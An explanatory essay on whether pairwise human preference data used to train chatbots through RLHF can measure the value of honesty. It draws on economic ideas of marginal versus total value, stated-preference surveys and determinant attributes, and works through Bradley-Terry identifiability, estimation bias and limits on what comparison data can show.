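# Can pairwise human preference data capture the value of essential but abundant goods?

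## Comparison feedback, nonmarket goods and the question that joins them

Pairwise human preference data record people's choices between two answers that an AI model has given to the same prompt. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many of these choices and use them to teach a model which kinds of answer people like. Economists use a similar, older method in which they ask people to choose between policies to learn what clean air or an unspoiled coast is worth to them. Both methods infer value from choices, and both have difficulty valuing things that matter a great deal but are nearly always present.

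Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is all right to take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day, and it gives two answers. The first is yes for most adults, with a reminder to keep to the dose on each packet and a suggestion that anyone with stomach or kidney trouble ask a pharmacist. The second gives the same advice in the same order, but in short, friendly sentences with the key words in bold. An annotator (a person who compares answers for training or research) picks the second. The developer has learned something about the style she prefers, but has it learned anything about how much she values honesty?

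We seem to learn nothing from her choice about how much she values honesty, because both answers were honest and she would have chosen the same one however much she cared about it. But if the friendly answer had contained an invented dose, she would very likely have rejected it, with or without the bold type, provided she noticed.

### From choices to a trained model

Developers call the standard procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with annotators reading a prompt and two candidate answers and marking the better one. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the usual reason for asking for a choice instead of a grade, which is that comparisons are easier to collect than absolute scores and often more reliable. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert adds that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could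 write the better one. Some interfaces also let annotators mark how much better the chosen answer is. Annotators for early versions of Claude, for instance, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But nearly everyone reduces each judgment to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.

Next, the developer fits a reward model, a model that learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score. To get from choices to scores the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

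$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the friendly painkiller answer scores 2 and the plain one scores 1, the formula predicts that annotators will choose the friendly answer 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would raise that to 88, a difference of 3 would raise it to 95, and equal scores would give 50. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Any value that the two answers share therefore has no effect on the prediction.

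To fit the reward model, the developer's program gives each comparison a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if she took the friendly answer and 1.31 if she took the plain one, which the formula rated less likely. The program then adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over all comparisons as small as it can.

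*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that this formula is a binary logit model, economists' standard tool for analysing choices such as the one between bus and car, and traces it back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. As is usual with a logit, comparisons can identify differences in score but never the level, and only for the kinds of answer they cover.

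In the last step the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because far away from it the reward model's scores stop being reliable and degenerate answers can score well. Rawat gives the ideal result in closed form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 7.4. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but rests on the same Bradley-Terry formula.)

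So the scores summarize what annotators liked, but they also come to determine how often a model writes one kind of answer or another. Each answer gets only one score. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into it, along with the annotator's culture and the interface she used. From here on, a "property" is any feature of an answer that people may value, such as honesty or length. The comparisons have to supply the weight of each property relative to the others.

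### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith noted in the eighteenth century that nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but will buy a great deal. Versions of this observation go back to Plato. Economists resolved the puzzle in the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras distinguished two quantities that had both been called "value". The marginal value of a good, which its price follows, is the value of a little more or less of it, starting from the present amount. Its total value is the value of having the present amount instead of none.

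An invented example illustrates the gap. A household uses 160 litres of water a day. It would pay 50 dollars for the first ten litres, which its members need to drink, 5 dollars for the next fifty, which they use for cooking and washing, and 10 cents for the last hundred, which they use on the garden. The total value is 55.10 dollars a day. But each of the last hundred litres is worth only a tenth of a cent, and if water sells at that price, the daily bill is 16 cents. The bill is based on the right value for one litre more or less, but it understates what the household would lose if it had no water by a factor of more than 300.

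### Why economists began to ask

Unlike water, which has a price, a nonmarket good is something people value but nobody buys or sells, such as clean air. For some of these goods, people's behaviour does not reveal the value either. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes people who would give something up to keep a wilderness intact although they will never go there, so neither their purchases nor their travel shows that they value it. In 1943 the economist Howard Bowen proposed polling a representative sample of the public instead, and Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup reached a similar conclusion in 1947.

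Oil spills made the idea famous. After the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989, the state paid for a survey, on which Carson worked, that put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid another such spill at about $3 billion, against an estimate of $4 million for lost recreation; Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 a US government agency commissioned a similar study, which according to Virginia Tech (2017) arrived at $153 per household and $17.2 billion in all. (McFadden, of the logit model, was one of the economists behind the $4 million figure.)

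Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain or keep a good. Stated preference surveys infer such values from what people say they would choose, vote for or pay. In contingent valuation, one of the two main forms, respondents typically read about a plan and what it would cost their household, often as a tax, and say whether they would vote for it. How far to trust the answers has been in dispute since the Alaskan case. Carson argues for asking anyway because the alternatives are extreme. An analyst who cannot put a figure on a good either leaves it out, which values it at zero, or supports a ban on whatever would harm it, which gives it unlimited value. AI developers likewise can either train on comparisons in which honesty hardly figures or impose honesty as a flat rule.

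### How far honesty resembles water

The economic distinction between marginal and total value also applies to comparison feedback. Honesty is abundant in a good chatbot's answers, as water is in a house with running taps. An annotator who prefers a warm answer to one with a slightly fuller account of its uncertainties shows something about how she values a little more honesty when she already has plenty, but nothing about how she would feel towards a chatbot that lied to her. Her choices don't show that she ranks warmth above honesty, just as water bills don't show that people would sooner go without water than without jewellery.

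The likeness is loose in other respects. First, the answers that annotators compare have no price. In a discrete choice experiment, the other main form of stated preference survey, respondents choose between options that differ in several features. One of these is usually a cost, so the researcher can convert the rest into money. Reward model scores can't be converted this way. A difference of one point means that annotators split 73 to 27, and if they began to choose more carelessly, every difference would shrink even if they valued the answers as much as before. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) have tried to supply the missing unit in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* by asking annotators for their willingness to pay.

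Annotators also have no budget. A respondent who believes her taxes will rise has a reason to think about what else she could do with the money. An annotator who chooses an answer gives up only the other answer, so her choices can reflect only the tradeoffs that the pair happens to contain, such as giving up a little warmth for a little accuracy.

The most important difference between water and honesty is that one honest answer doesn't make the next less valuable. The last litre of water is worth little because earlier litres have already met the urgent needs, but an honest answer about painkillers doesn't reduce the need for honesty in the next answer, which may be about a mortgage. Honesty is abundant only in the sense that most answers have it. It shows up weakly in comparisons because the two answers seldom differ in it, not because people need less of it. A developer who finds a low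 weight on honesty therefore can't treat it as a reason to supply less, the way a water company can reasonably treat a low price as a reason not to pipe in another litre.

### What human comparisons still do

By 2026, human choices are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes human feedback alongside two others, automatic checking and rubrics. Automatic checking is used mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can test an answer against a known solution. A rubric is a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies to an answer, and a formula combines the results into a single score. Where no automatic check exists, rubrics and preference comparisons are the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). Developers also use rubrics to generate artificial comparisons, and derive rubrics from comparisons.

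*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, while one major provider uses Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. It also reports that providers disclose little about their methods, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the work human annotators still do. Businesses do still pay for human judgements. Lambert notes that Arena, which grew out of a public website for comparing chatbots, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, beyond training, human judgements also underlie safety filters, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).

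The substitutes do not remove the difficulty with honesty. The two painkiller answers give an AI judge no more information about honesty than they give a person, and, as Rawat observes, the judge's verdicts no longer trace back to any sample of people. Rubrics are more promising because they can list honesty by name, but somebody must still decide how many points it is worth against clarity or warmth. Automatic checks can verify a sum, but they don't determine that weighting either.

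### Preferences and values

Some critics think preferences were the wrong thing to collect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach "preferentist" and object that a preference is only an ordering of two options, with no record of the reasons for it. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, so the ordering alone is a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new situation. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never define or describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. Their sample stops in 2024, so it reflects the literature behind present methods better than it reflects the newest work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the objection to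 utility functions, which it argues cannot properly distinguish values from other signals. Even Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), who wrote about RLHF from within the field in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, preferred to treat a reward model as a target for training and not as an accurate picture of what people value.

Much of this seems right, but it is a broader complaint than the one about abundant goods. Even a reader who rejects it entirely, and holds that only satisfied preferences matter, cannot learn from the painkiller pair how strongly the annotator prefers honest answers to dishonest ones. Her preference may be definite, but the pair did not test it.

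### Identification, reporting and training

That leaves three questions, and a yes to one of them does not guarantee a yes to the others.

The value of honesty is identifiable if developers could determine how much honesty matters from unlimited comparisons by flawless annotators. Whether they could depends on which pairs people see and what the developer assumes about the scores, not on how careful the annotators are. For example, a million copies of the painkiller pair would leave the weight of honesty as uncertain as one copy does.

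When an answer contains a lapse, meaning that it lacks a property that is usually present, as with the invented dose, people report the value of that property well only if they notice the lapse, have a view about how bad it is, and express that view in their choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF relies on the assumptions that people have a preference between the answers and that the task captures it. They tested two datasets of human feedback for consistency. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably do reflect stable preferences, so their doubts apply more to judgements about contested matters such as harm than to whether a dose is correct.

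Training may not preserve the value that the comparisons capture. A reward model learns to predict annotators' choices, but its developer then uses it to train a chatbot. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", since a model that predicts choices better need not produce a better chatbot. A developer could have well-chosen pairs and attentive annotators and still end up with a chatbot that writes the friendly answer with the wrong dose.

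## What a comparison shows about a property both answers share

Whether comparisons can identify the value of honesty is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose annotators care about only two properties, honesty and style, and the score of an answer is a weighted sum of them:

$$r = w_H h + w_S s$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the answer's levels of honesty and style, and $w_H$ and $w_S$ are the weights the developer hopes to learn. (A real reward model is a neural network without a separate dial for honesty, but the same reasoning applies to any property that moves its score.) The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

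$$r_A - r_B = w_H (h_A - h_B) + w_S (s_A - s_B)$$

When both answers are equally honest, the first bracket is zero, so $w_H$ has no effect on which answer annotators choose. If the friendly painkiller answer is one unit better in style and $w_S$ is 1, annotators choose it 73 times in 100 whether $w_H$ is 0, 4 or 400, so we can't estimate $w_H$ from this pair.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its system infers from a person's choices how much weight to put on each of several measures of quality (29 in a task about summarising radiology reports), then blends models that each specialise in one measure. The choices provide no direct information about any weighted combination of the measures on which the compared answers score the same. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what a dataset covers. Because the weights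 must sum to one, evidence that someone cares a lot about style can also lower the estimated weight of honesty, even though no pair has tested honesty.

Adding dishonest answers to the dataset helps only if some of them are compared with honest ones. The estimate depends on within-pair variation, the extent to which the two answers in a comparison differ in the property. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, defines identifiability relative to the network of comparisons. If the items fall into two groups and nobody has compared across them, the data don't determine how one group's scores relate to the other's. A developer could collect thousands of answers with invented doses, compare each with another equally false one, and learn a lot about style in false answers without learning how much falsehood lowers an answer's score.

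### Ten thousand pairs

Usually honesty differs in a few pairs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs. In 100 of them, one answer is honest and the other contains a lapse, with no difference in style. In the other 9,900, the answers are equally honest but differ by one unit of style. If the true weights are 1 for style and 4 for honesty, annotators choose the better-styled answer 73% of the time and the honest answer 98% of the time.

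Only the 100 pairs inform the weight of honesty. For a property that differs by one unit in $n$ pairs and by nothing elsewhere, the standard error of its weight in a logit model is

$$\text{SE}(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that an annotator picks the answer with more of it.

| | Style | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which it differs | 9,900 | 100 |
| True weight | 1 | 4 |
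| Standard error | 0.023 | 0.75 |
| Typical 95% interval | 0.96 to 1.04 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

Rarity accounts for a factor of ten in the standard error, since the square root of 99 is about ten. If honesty had a weight of 1, like style, its standard error would be 0.23. The annotators' near-unanimity accounts for the rest, because it is hard to estimate the strength of a preference from choices that almost always go one way. The interval for honesty still lies well above the one for style, so a hundred pairs are enough to show that a lapse matters more than a unit of style, but not how much more.

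The developer may never look, though. Developers often test a reward model by measuring how often it predicts annotators' choices on pairs it has not seen. With the right weights, a model would be correct on 73.4% of pairs like these. A model that ignored honesty would give both answers the same score in the 1% of pairs with a lapse and guess right half the time, so its overall accuracy would be 72.9%, half a percentage point lower. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about one percentage point, and only about 20 of the pairs would contain a lapse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their calibration and their effect on the trained chatbot as well as by accuracy. That seems wise here, although calibration averaged over all pairs would miss the gap almost as easily.

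### Whether rarity biases the weight

In the example, the 100 pairs give a noisy estimate of the right number, and they don't systematically undervalue what is common. A thousand times as many pairs in the same proportions would cut the standard error for honesty from 0.75 to 0.024, about the same as the current standard error for style.

Shen and colleagues prove that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the pairs vary in every property, the estimated weights converge on the true ones as independent comparisons accumulate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a similar result for choice probabilities, but only for the kinds of pair that occur in the data. Small samples need not mislead if the developer reports the uncertainty. When Shen and colleagues simulated people who behaved exactly as their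 model assumes, the model's 90% intervals were wide after only ten comparisons, but they contained the true value about 89% of the time.

If anything, plain fitting on few pairs tends to overestimate the weight of honesty. In the example, annotators have a 16% chance of picking the honest answer in all 100 pairs. If they do, no finite weight fits best, and the program would keep raising the weight of honesty until the developer stopped it.

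Some direct evidence also suggests that a strongly held common value survives pooling when the compared options differ on it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers users who want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour too strongly for any difference in taste to offset. A single reward model trained on enough of their comparisons scores safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. It still did so in a test where users with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the rest, though it also overrated behaviour that served the majority's goal.

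So for a weight to be wrong on average, something besides rarity has to go wrong. Four things commonly do.

Regularisation is the simplest. To stop weights from running away, developers commonly add a penalty for large ones. Take a penalty equal to half the square of each weight, and suppose the choices split exactly as expected. The fitted weight of style stays at 1.00, since 9,900 pairs easily outvote the penalty, but the weight of honesty falls from 4 to 3. With ten lapses instead of 100 it would fall to 1.6, and with none it would be zero. Here rarity does lead to undervaluation, but only because the developer chose zero as the value to fall back on. The system of Shen and colleagues falls back on equal weights for all measures, so a shortage of evidence makes it overrate trivial properties as readily as it underrates vital ones. (In a pilot, a stronger pull towards equal weights made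 its predictions of people's choices worse.)

A second source of bias is correlation between properties. Suppose that every answer with an invented dose also lacks the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and that this suggestion varies nowhere else in the data. The 100 pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights. Even if annotators care only about the dose, the penalty above would split the sum evenly, giving about 1.7 to honesty and 1.7 to the pharmacist suggestion. Adding that suggestion to an answer with an invented dose would then fully offset the score it lost for dishonesty.

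Partial overlap does less harm. If the model includes both properties, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the standard errors by 2.3 but shifts neither estimate in a large sample. If the model leaves one out, the other absorbs its weight and the estimate is biased. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures features such as length, sentiment and sycophancy in both answers and adds terms to the training objective to correct for them. This can work only for features someone has thought to measure. Attention is harder to correct for. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone cannot separate how much people value a property from how much they attend to it, so a low weight may only mean that annotators did not notice the lapses.

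Selection is the third source. Collecting extra pairs with lapses in them makes the estimated weight of honesty more precise without biasing a correct model. Selection can bias the weights when it depends on the annotators' choices. Teams often keep only judgements that pass a consistency check, as Shen and colleagues did when they dropped any choice by their simulated judges that changed with the order of the two answers. If a team asks two annotators independently and keeps only the pairs on which they agree, a 73% majority becomes 88% in the retained data, which doubles the fitted weight. Doing this for every pair leaves the ratios between weights unchanged, but doing it only for pairs about harm would make harm look twice as important relative to style as it is.

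Selecting answers before annotation can have the opposite effect. If a filter removes crude falsehoods but lets subtle ones through, annotators see only the subtle ones. The developer then learns a weight that is right for subtle falsehoods but too low for crude ones.

Misspecification, the last of the four, means that the assumed formula is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting then finds the closest approximation the formula allows, where "closest" means on average over the pairs in the dataset. Common kinds of pair dominate the average, and a rare kind can fit very badly without affecting it much. They checked this on synthetic data. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula and 6.6 points when they did not, although the fitted scores had come close to the same target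 in both cases. More data of the same kind would remove most of the first error but not the second. (They also warn that the formula may be a poor fit when someone has made the better answer by editing the worse one, which is an obvious way to produce a clean contrast in honesty.)

Their results on real data give some idea of how much the mix of pairs matters. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy, and the one trained on SHP reached 78%. The two trained on datasets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to low connectivity, meaning that the training pairs hardly vary in some of the ways the test pairs do. For a weighted sum like the one above, connectivity depends on the direction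 in which the pairs vary least, which in the worked example is honesty. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test labels came from another reward model, not from people. Still, the usual worry is that general comparisons are a poor guide to safety, and here comparisons about safety were the poorer guide to general preferences.

### Small steps and a long fall

A weighted sum can be misspecified even if every weight is exact, because it assumes that each step down in honesty lowers an answer's value by the same amount. That is unlikely for an essential good. The household's first litre of water, for example, is worth far more than its last.

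Let the level of honesty be the share of an answer's claims that are true, and let its value be the natural logarithm of that level. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by the level. At a level of 0.99 the slope is 1.01, so a developer who measures it there perfectly and extends it in a straight line will predict that a fall to 0.01 costs

$$1.01 \times (0.99 - 0.01) \approx 0.99$$

The true loss is

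$$\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.01 = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$$

With a difference of 0.99, annotators would choose the honest answer 73% of the time, about as often as they choose the better-styled painkiller answer. With a difference of 4.6, they would choose the honest answer 99% of the time. The straight line describes the marginal value of honesty accurately but its total value very badly.

Nobody has shown that the value of honesty is logarithmic, and if it were linear there would be no gap. Comparisons between good answers can hardly settle which it is. When honesty falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss is 0.01015 if its value is logarithmic and 0.01010 if it is linear with the same slope at 0.99. A developer who already knew that slope would need about six billion such comparisons to tell the two apart from choices alone. A few comparisons that include a large fall in honesty would be enough.

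Mixing in a few such comparisons helps less if the developer keeps fitting a straight line. Suppose that 9,900 pairs compare a level of 0.99 with 0.89, and 100 compare 0.99 with 0.01. The best-fitting weight is 1.7, which predicts that annotators will choose the honest answer over the almost wholly false one 84% of the time instead of 99%. If half of the pairs are of each kind, the best-fitting weight is 4.1, which is nearly right for the large fall but predicts a 60% majority for the small one, where the true figure is 53%. Honesty appears more important in the second dataset only because the mix of pairs is different, since the annotators and their values are the same in both.

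A neural network can fit a curve to both kinds of pair, so it can avoid this error. But it still needs the large falls in its training data to place the bend correctly.

### Important and determinant attributes

Consumer researchers encountered a version of this problem in the 1960s, when buyers said that a product feature mattered greatly but it seemed to have no influence on what they bought. Myers and Alpert (1968), in *Determinant Buying Attitudes*, argued that only a few of the many attitudes people hold about a product "determine" their purchases. Lindgren, in *The Convergent Validity of Selected Methods of Determinant Attribute Identification*, recounts their example of car safety, which many buyers considered important although they saw no great difference in it between models. Safety was therefore an important attribute but not a determinant one. Researchers using the resulting method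 ask people how important each attribute is and how much the brands differ in it, then multiply the answers.

Lindgren tried the method on 237 students and six fast-food chains in Kent, Ohio. The students ranked fast service third in importance out of nine attributes, but they thought the chains differed less in speed than in anything else. When Lindgren multiplied the ratings for importance and difference, fast service came last. The students ranked discounts and coupons least important but thought the chains differed most in them. Lindgren found that discounts best separated students who bought fast food during the seven weeks from those who did not.

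That last result rests on only 31 non-buyers, and the four methods Lindgren compared did not all identify the same attributes as determinant. So important and determinant attributes are easier to distinguish in principle than in a dataset. Still, an owner of one of these chains should not have concluded from the students' purchases that students would put up with slow service.

Airline safety is the standard example today. In *Determining important attributes for assessing the attractiveness of airlines*, Medina-Muñoz, Medina-Muñoz and Suárez-Cabrera (2018) found that passengers at a large Spanish airport put "safety and punctuality", which the study treated as one category, among the most important. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of a flight and observes that airlines hardly ever compete on it. The safety records of airlines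 of the same type and region are usually statistically indistinguishable.

Savage's model of a passenger's choice shows why even a great concern for safety may not affect bookings. Let $S$ be the probability that a flight passes without a crash, $p$ the fare, and $\theta$ the amount by which a passenger values not being in a crash. If two airlines are alike in other respects, and one is both safer and dearer, a passenger is indifferent between them when

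$$\theta = \frac{p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}$$

If the safer of two airlines charges 50 dollars more and its chance of a crash is lower by one in ten million, only passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than 500 million dollars will choose it. If the two are equally safe, safety can't affect the choice, however much passengers value it. Passengers who would give nearly everything they own to avoid a crash will still choose by fare and departure time, and an analyst who had only their bookings could mistakenly conclude that they don't care about safety.

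Equal records are only part of the explanation. Crashes are so rare that passengers could not spot a moderate difference in safety, and airlines are reluctant to advertise their safety because it reminds people of danger. Booking data therefore can't show whether passengers see no difference or see one and ignore it. Passengers do change their behaviour when the difference is plain. Savage reports that they have shunned some notoriously bad airlines, and that an American airline lost about 10 to 15% of one month's demand after a crash, in data from 1960 to 1985. In Taiwan, monthly demand fell by about 22% for two and a half months. These losses are small and short-lived, perhaps because people often can't tell whether a crash was the airline's fault.

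Researchers can also create the variation themselves. Molin, Blangé and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to pay for safety improvements in passenger air travel*, note that models of passengers' choices mostly leave out the risk of an accident. They asked 161 passengers in the Netherlands to choose between hypothetical flights that differed in perceived safety, price and other features. The passengers traded safety against money, and the safer a flight already seemed, the less they were willing to pay for an improvement. This was a convenience sample, but the result is what we would expect if the value of safety follows a curve like the logarithm above. A survey that offered only very safe flights would have found a low willingness to pay, which would have been accurate for those flights.

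### A weight needs a range

Lund and Williams (1982), in *Public opinion surveys on occupant crash protection*, found that 90% of new-car owners and prospective buyers in the United States were interested in ratings of how well cars protect people in crashes. When the same people chose among 32 hypothetical cars, the make influenced them most, followed by price and fuel economy. The influence of a feature in such an exercise depends on how far the researchers let it vary, so this order is not necessarily a ranking of what buyers care about. If the cheapest and most expensive cars had differed by only 50 dollars, price would hardly have influenced their choices.

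Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several attributes, have turned this into a rule: an attribute's weight must be proportional to the range of levels it covers. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example of what happens when the rule is ignored. A buyer gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. A common practice is to give the best car on each attribute 10 points and the worst 0, which makes a 200-dollar difference count as the whole range of price. The cheapest car then wins by a wide margin, although it is no better than the others on any other attribute. If the weights reflect the actual ranges, price gets 18% and the most expensive car wins, as it should.

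People seldom make this correction unprompted. In Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, subjects changed their weights too little when the experimenters changed the ranges. Monat puts their average adjustment at 0.34 on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that the range had no statistically detectable effect on direct ratings of importance. When the method made people weigh one named range against another, their weights adjusted more, but still less than the theory requires.

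Fischer's results support asking people about stated ranges, but Monat thinks people have fairly stable ideas of importance that they are reluctant to revise. He would rather keep those ideas and set the scale to run from the worst level a person can imagine to the best. Both approaches require someone to state the two ends of the scale.

The same goes for direct ratings of honesty. An annotator who rates the importance of honesty at ten out of ten may be thinking of outright lies, while the answers she is comparing differ only in how much detail they give about uncertainty. A developer who multiplied that difference by ten would overvalue it.

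## Why choices do not show how much a lapse matters

Even when an annotator notices a lapse, her choice shows only which answer she prefers. Suppose she compares a correct answer about painkillers with one that invents a dose, and picks the correct one. In the next pair, the answers are identical except that one misspells "paracetamol", and she picks the correctly spelled one. If she repeated both comparisons, she would nearly always make the same choices. The invented dose could put someone in hospital, while the misspelling would hardly bother anyone, but the dataset records each choice as one win.

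Economists distinguish ordinal information, such as the finishing order of a race, from cardinal information, such as the runners' times, which also shows the size of the differences. Comparisons give ordinal information, which would be enough if training could correct every fault at once. In practice, improving some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation. The average penalty fell, but for 27 of the 100 it was higher than at the start. Deciding which answers may get worse requires information about how much each fault matters, which a list of wins does not contain.

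### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two models that differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 per prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall because 100 is more than 0.2 + 0.2.

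Their theorem generalises this. It concerns a developer who has preferences over whole models and wants the best model that training can reach from her starting point. Her preferences meet four standard conditions. She can rank any two models, her rankings never run in a circle, tiny changes in a model's probabilities don't make her ranking jump, and blending two models with the same third model doesn't reverse their order. Preferences of this kind are equivalent to maximising a sum:

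$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x, y)$ is the value of that answer. The developer's data show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The theorem states that no training method can find the best reachable model for every such preference and every set of reachable models.

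The proof uses two reachable models, one with the better answer to a medical prompt and the other with the better answer to a poetry prompt. Suppose two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which improvement matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method must give them the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, since the developers would agree on those too.

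Choices between answers to the same prompt do not put the values of answers to different prompts on a common scale. Adding 10 to the value of every possible answer to the medical prompt does not change which model is best, because every model has to answer that prompt. Multiplying those values by 10 can change which model is best, but it does not change any choice between two medical answers.

This worst-case result shows that no method is always right, but it does not show that methods usually go badly wrong. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case can be. It treats a model as a set of strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompts. There are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it has to use one strategy for many of them. For any starting model and any method,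 there is some set of values for which the result falls short of the best reachable model by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and no mistakes by annotators.

They expect this to hurt training for reasoning more than training for safety. A model that stops to check its work does well across many problems, but in a single comparison the checking often looks like clutter. To test this, they had another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, choose between two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. It usually chose the answer that didn't backtrack. They may overstate the contrast with safety, though. A chatbot that double-checks every dose would have the same problem, since in most pairs the dose would have been right anyway.

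### What repeated choices could reveal

Both theorems assume that annotators always pick the better answer. If they sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake, the size of a difference shows up in how often they choose each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula we can calculate it directly:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who choose answer A.

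However, $p$ may depend on how easily annotators can see which answer is better, not on how much the choice matters. If 99% of annotators reject the misspelling and 99% reject the invented dose, the formula gives a difference of 4.6 for both. This is Whitfill and Slocum's main objection to using Bradley-Terry scores to infer how much better one answer is.

The developer would also need to know the right formula in advance. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant where the chance of choosing A is its value divided by the sum of both values. Answers worth 2 and 1 then split annotators 67 to 33, and so do answers worth 200 and 100. A high-stakes prompt can therefore produce the same choices as a trivial one, and they prove that even unlimited data of this kind can still lead to a model far from the best.

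Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, it would be of little use for measuring large differences. Suppose the values in the three-prompt example were Bradley-Terry scores. Annotators would prefer the better style 55% of the time, which a few thousand judgements could establish. The medical answers differ by 100, so annotators would choose the dangerous one about once in $10^{43}$ judgements. The developer would see unanimous choices and could conclude only that the difference was large.

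Most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so they don't allow even a rough estimate for any one of them. The observed share is either 0 or 100%, whatever the true difference. Reward models address this by pooling similar pairs, which is how 100 lapses gave an estimate for the weight of honesty in the earlier example of 10,000 pairs. But that example assumed that all the lapses were equally bad. If half were invented doses and half were wrong publication dates, the label would be "win" for both, and the model would have to infer from the text which were worse.

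### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators to put a number on each preference. They hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, at about 15 dollars an hour. For each pair of answers, annotators ranked the better one first and entered how much they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some pairs, they instead gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements of answers from the comparison website Chatbot Arena and an older Anthropic dataset. The annotators reported that naming an amount took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

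A five-dollar improvement is worth five one-dollar improvements, but nobody knows how many "slightly better" ratings on a five-point scale equal one "much better". To make the dollar amounts comparable across annotators, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. In one example with a high value, 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the preferred one was more formal.

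They then trained a model to match these amounts by minimizing the squared gap between the difference in scores and the stated payment. They prove that this finds the best reachable model if there are payments for every possible pair and the payments reflect true values.

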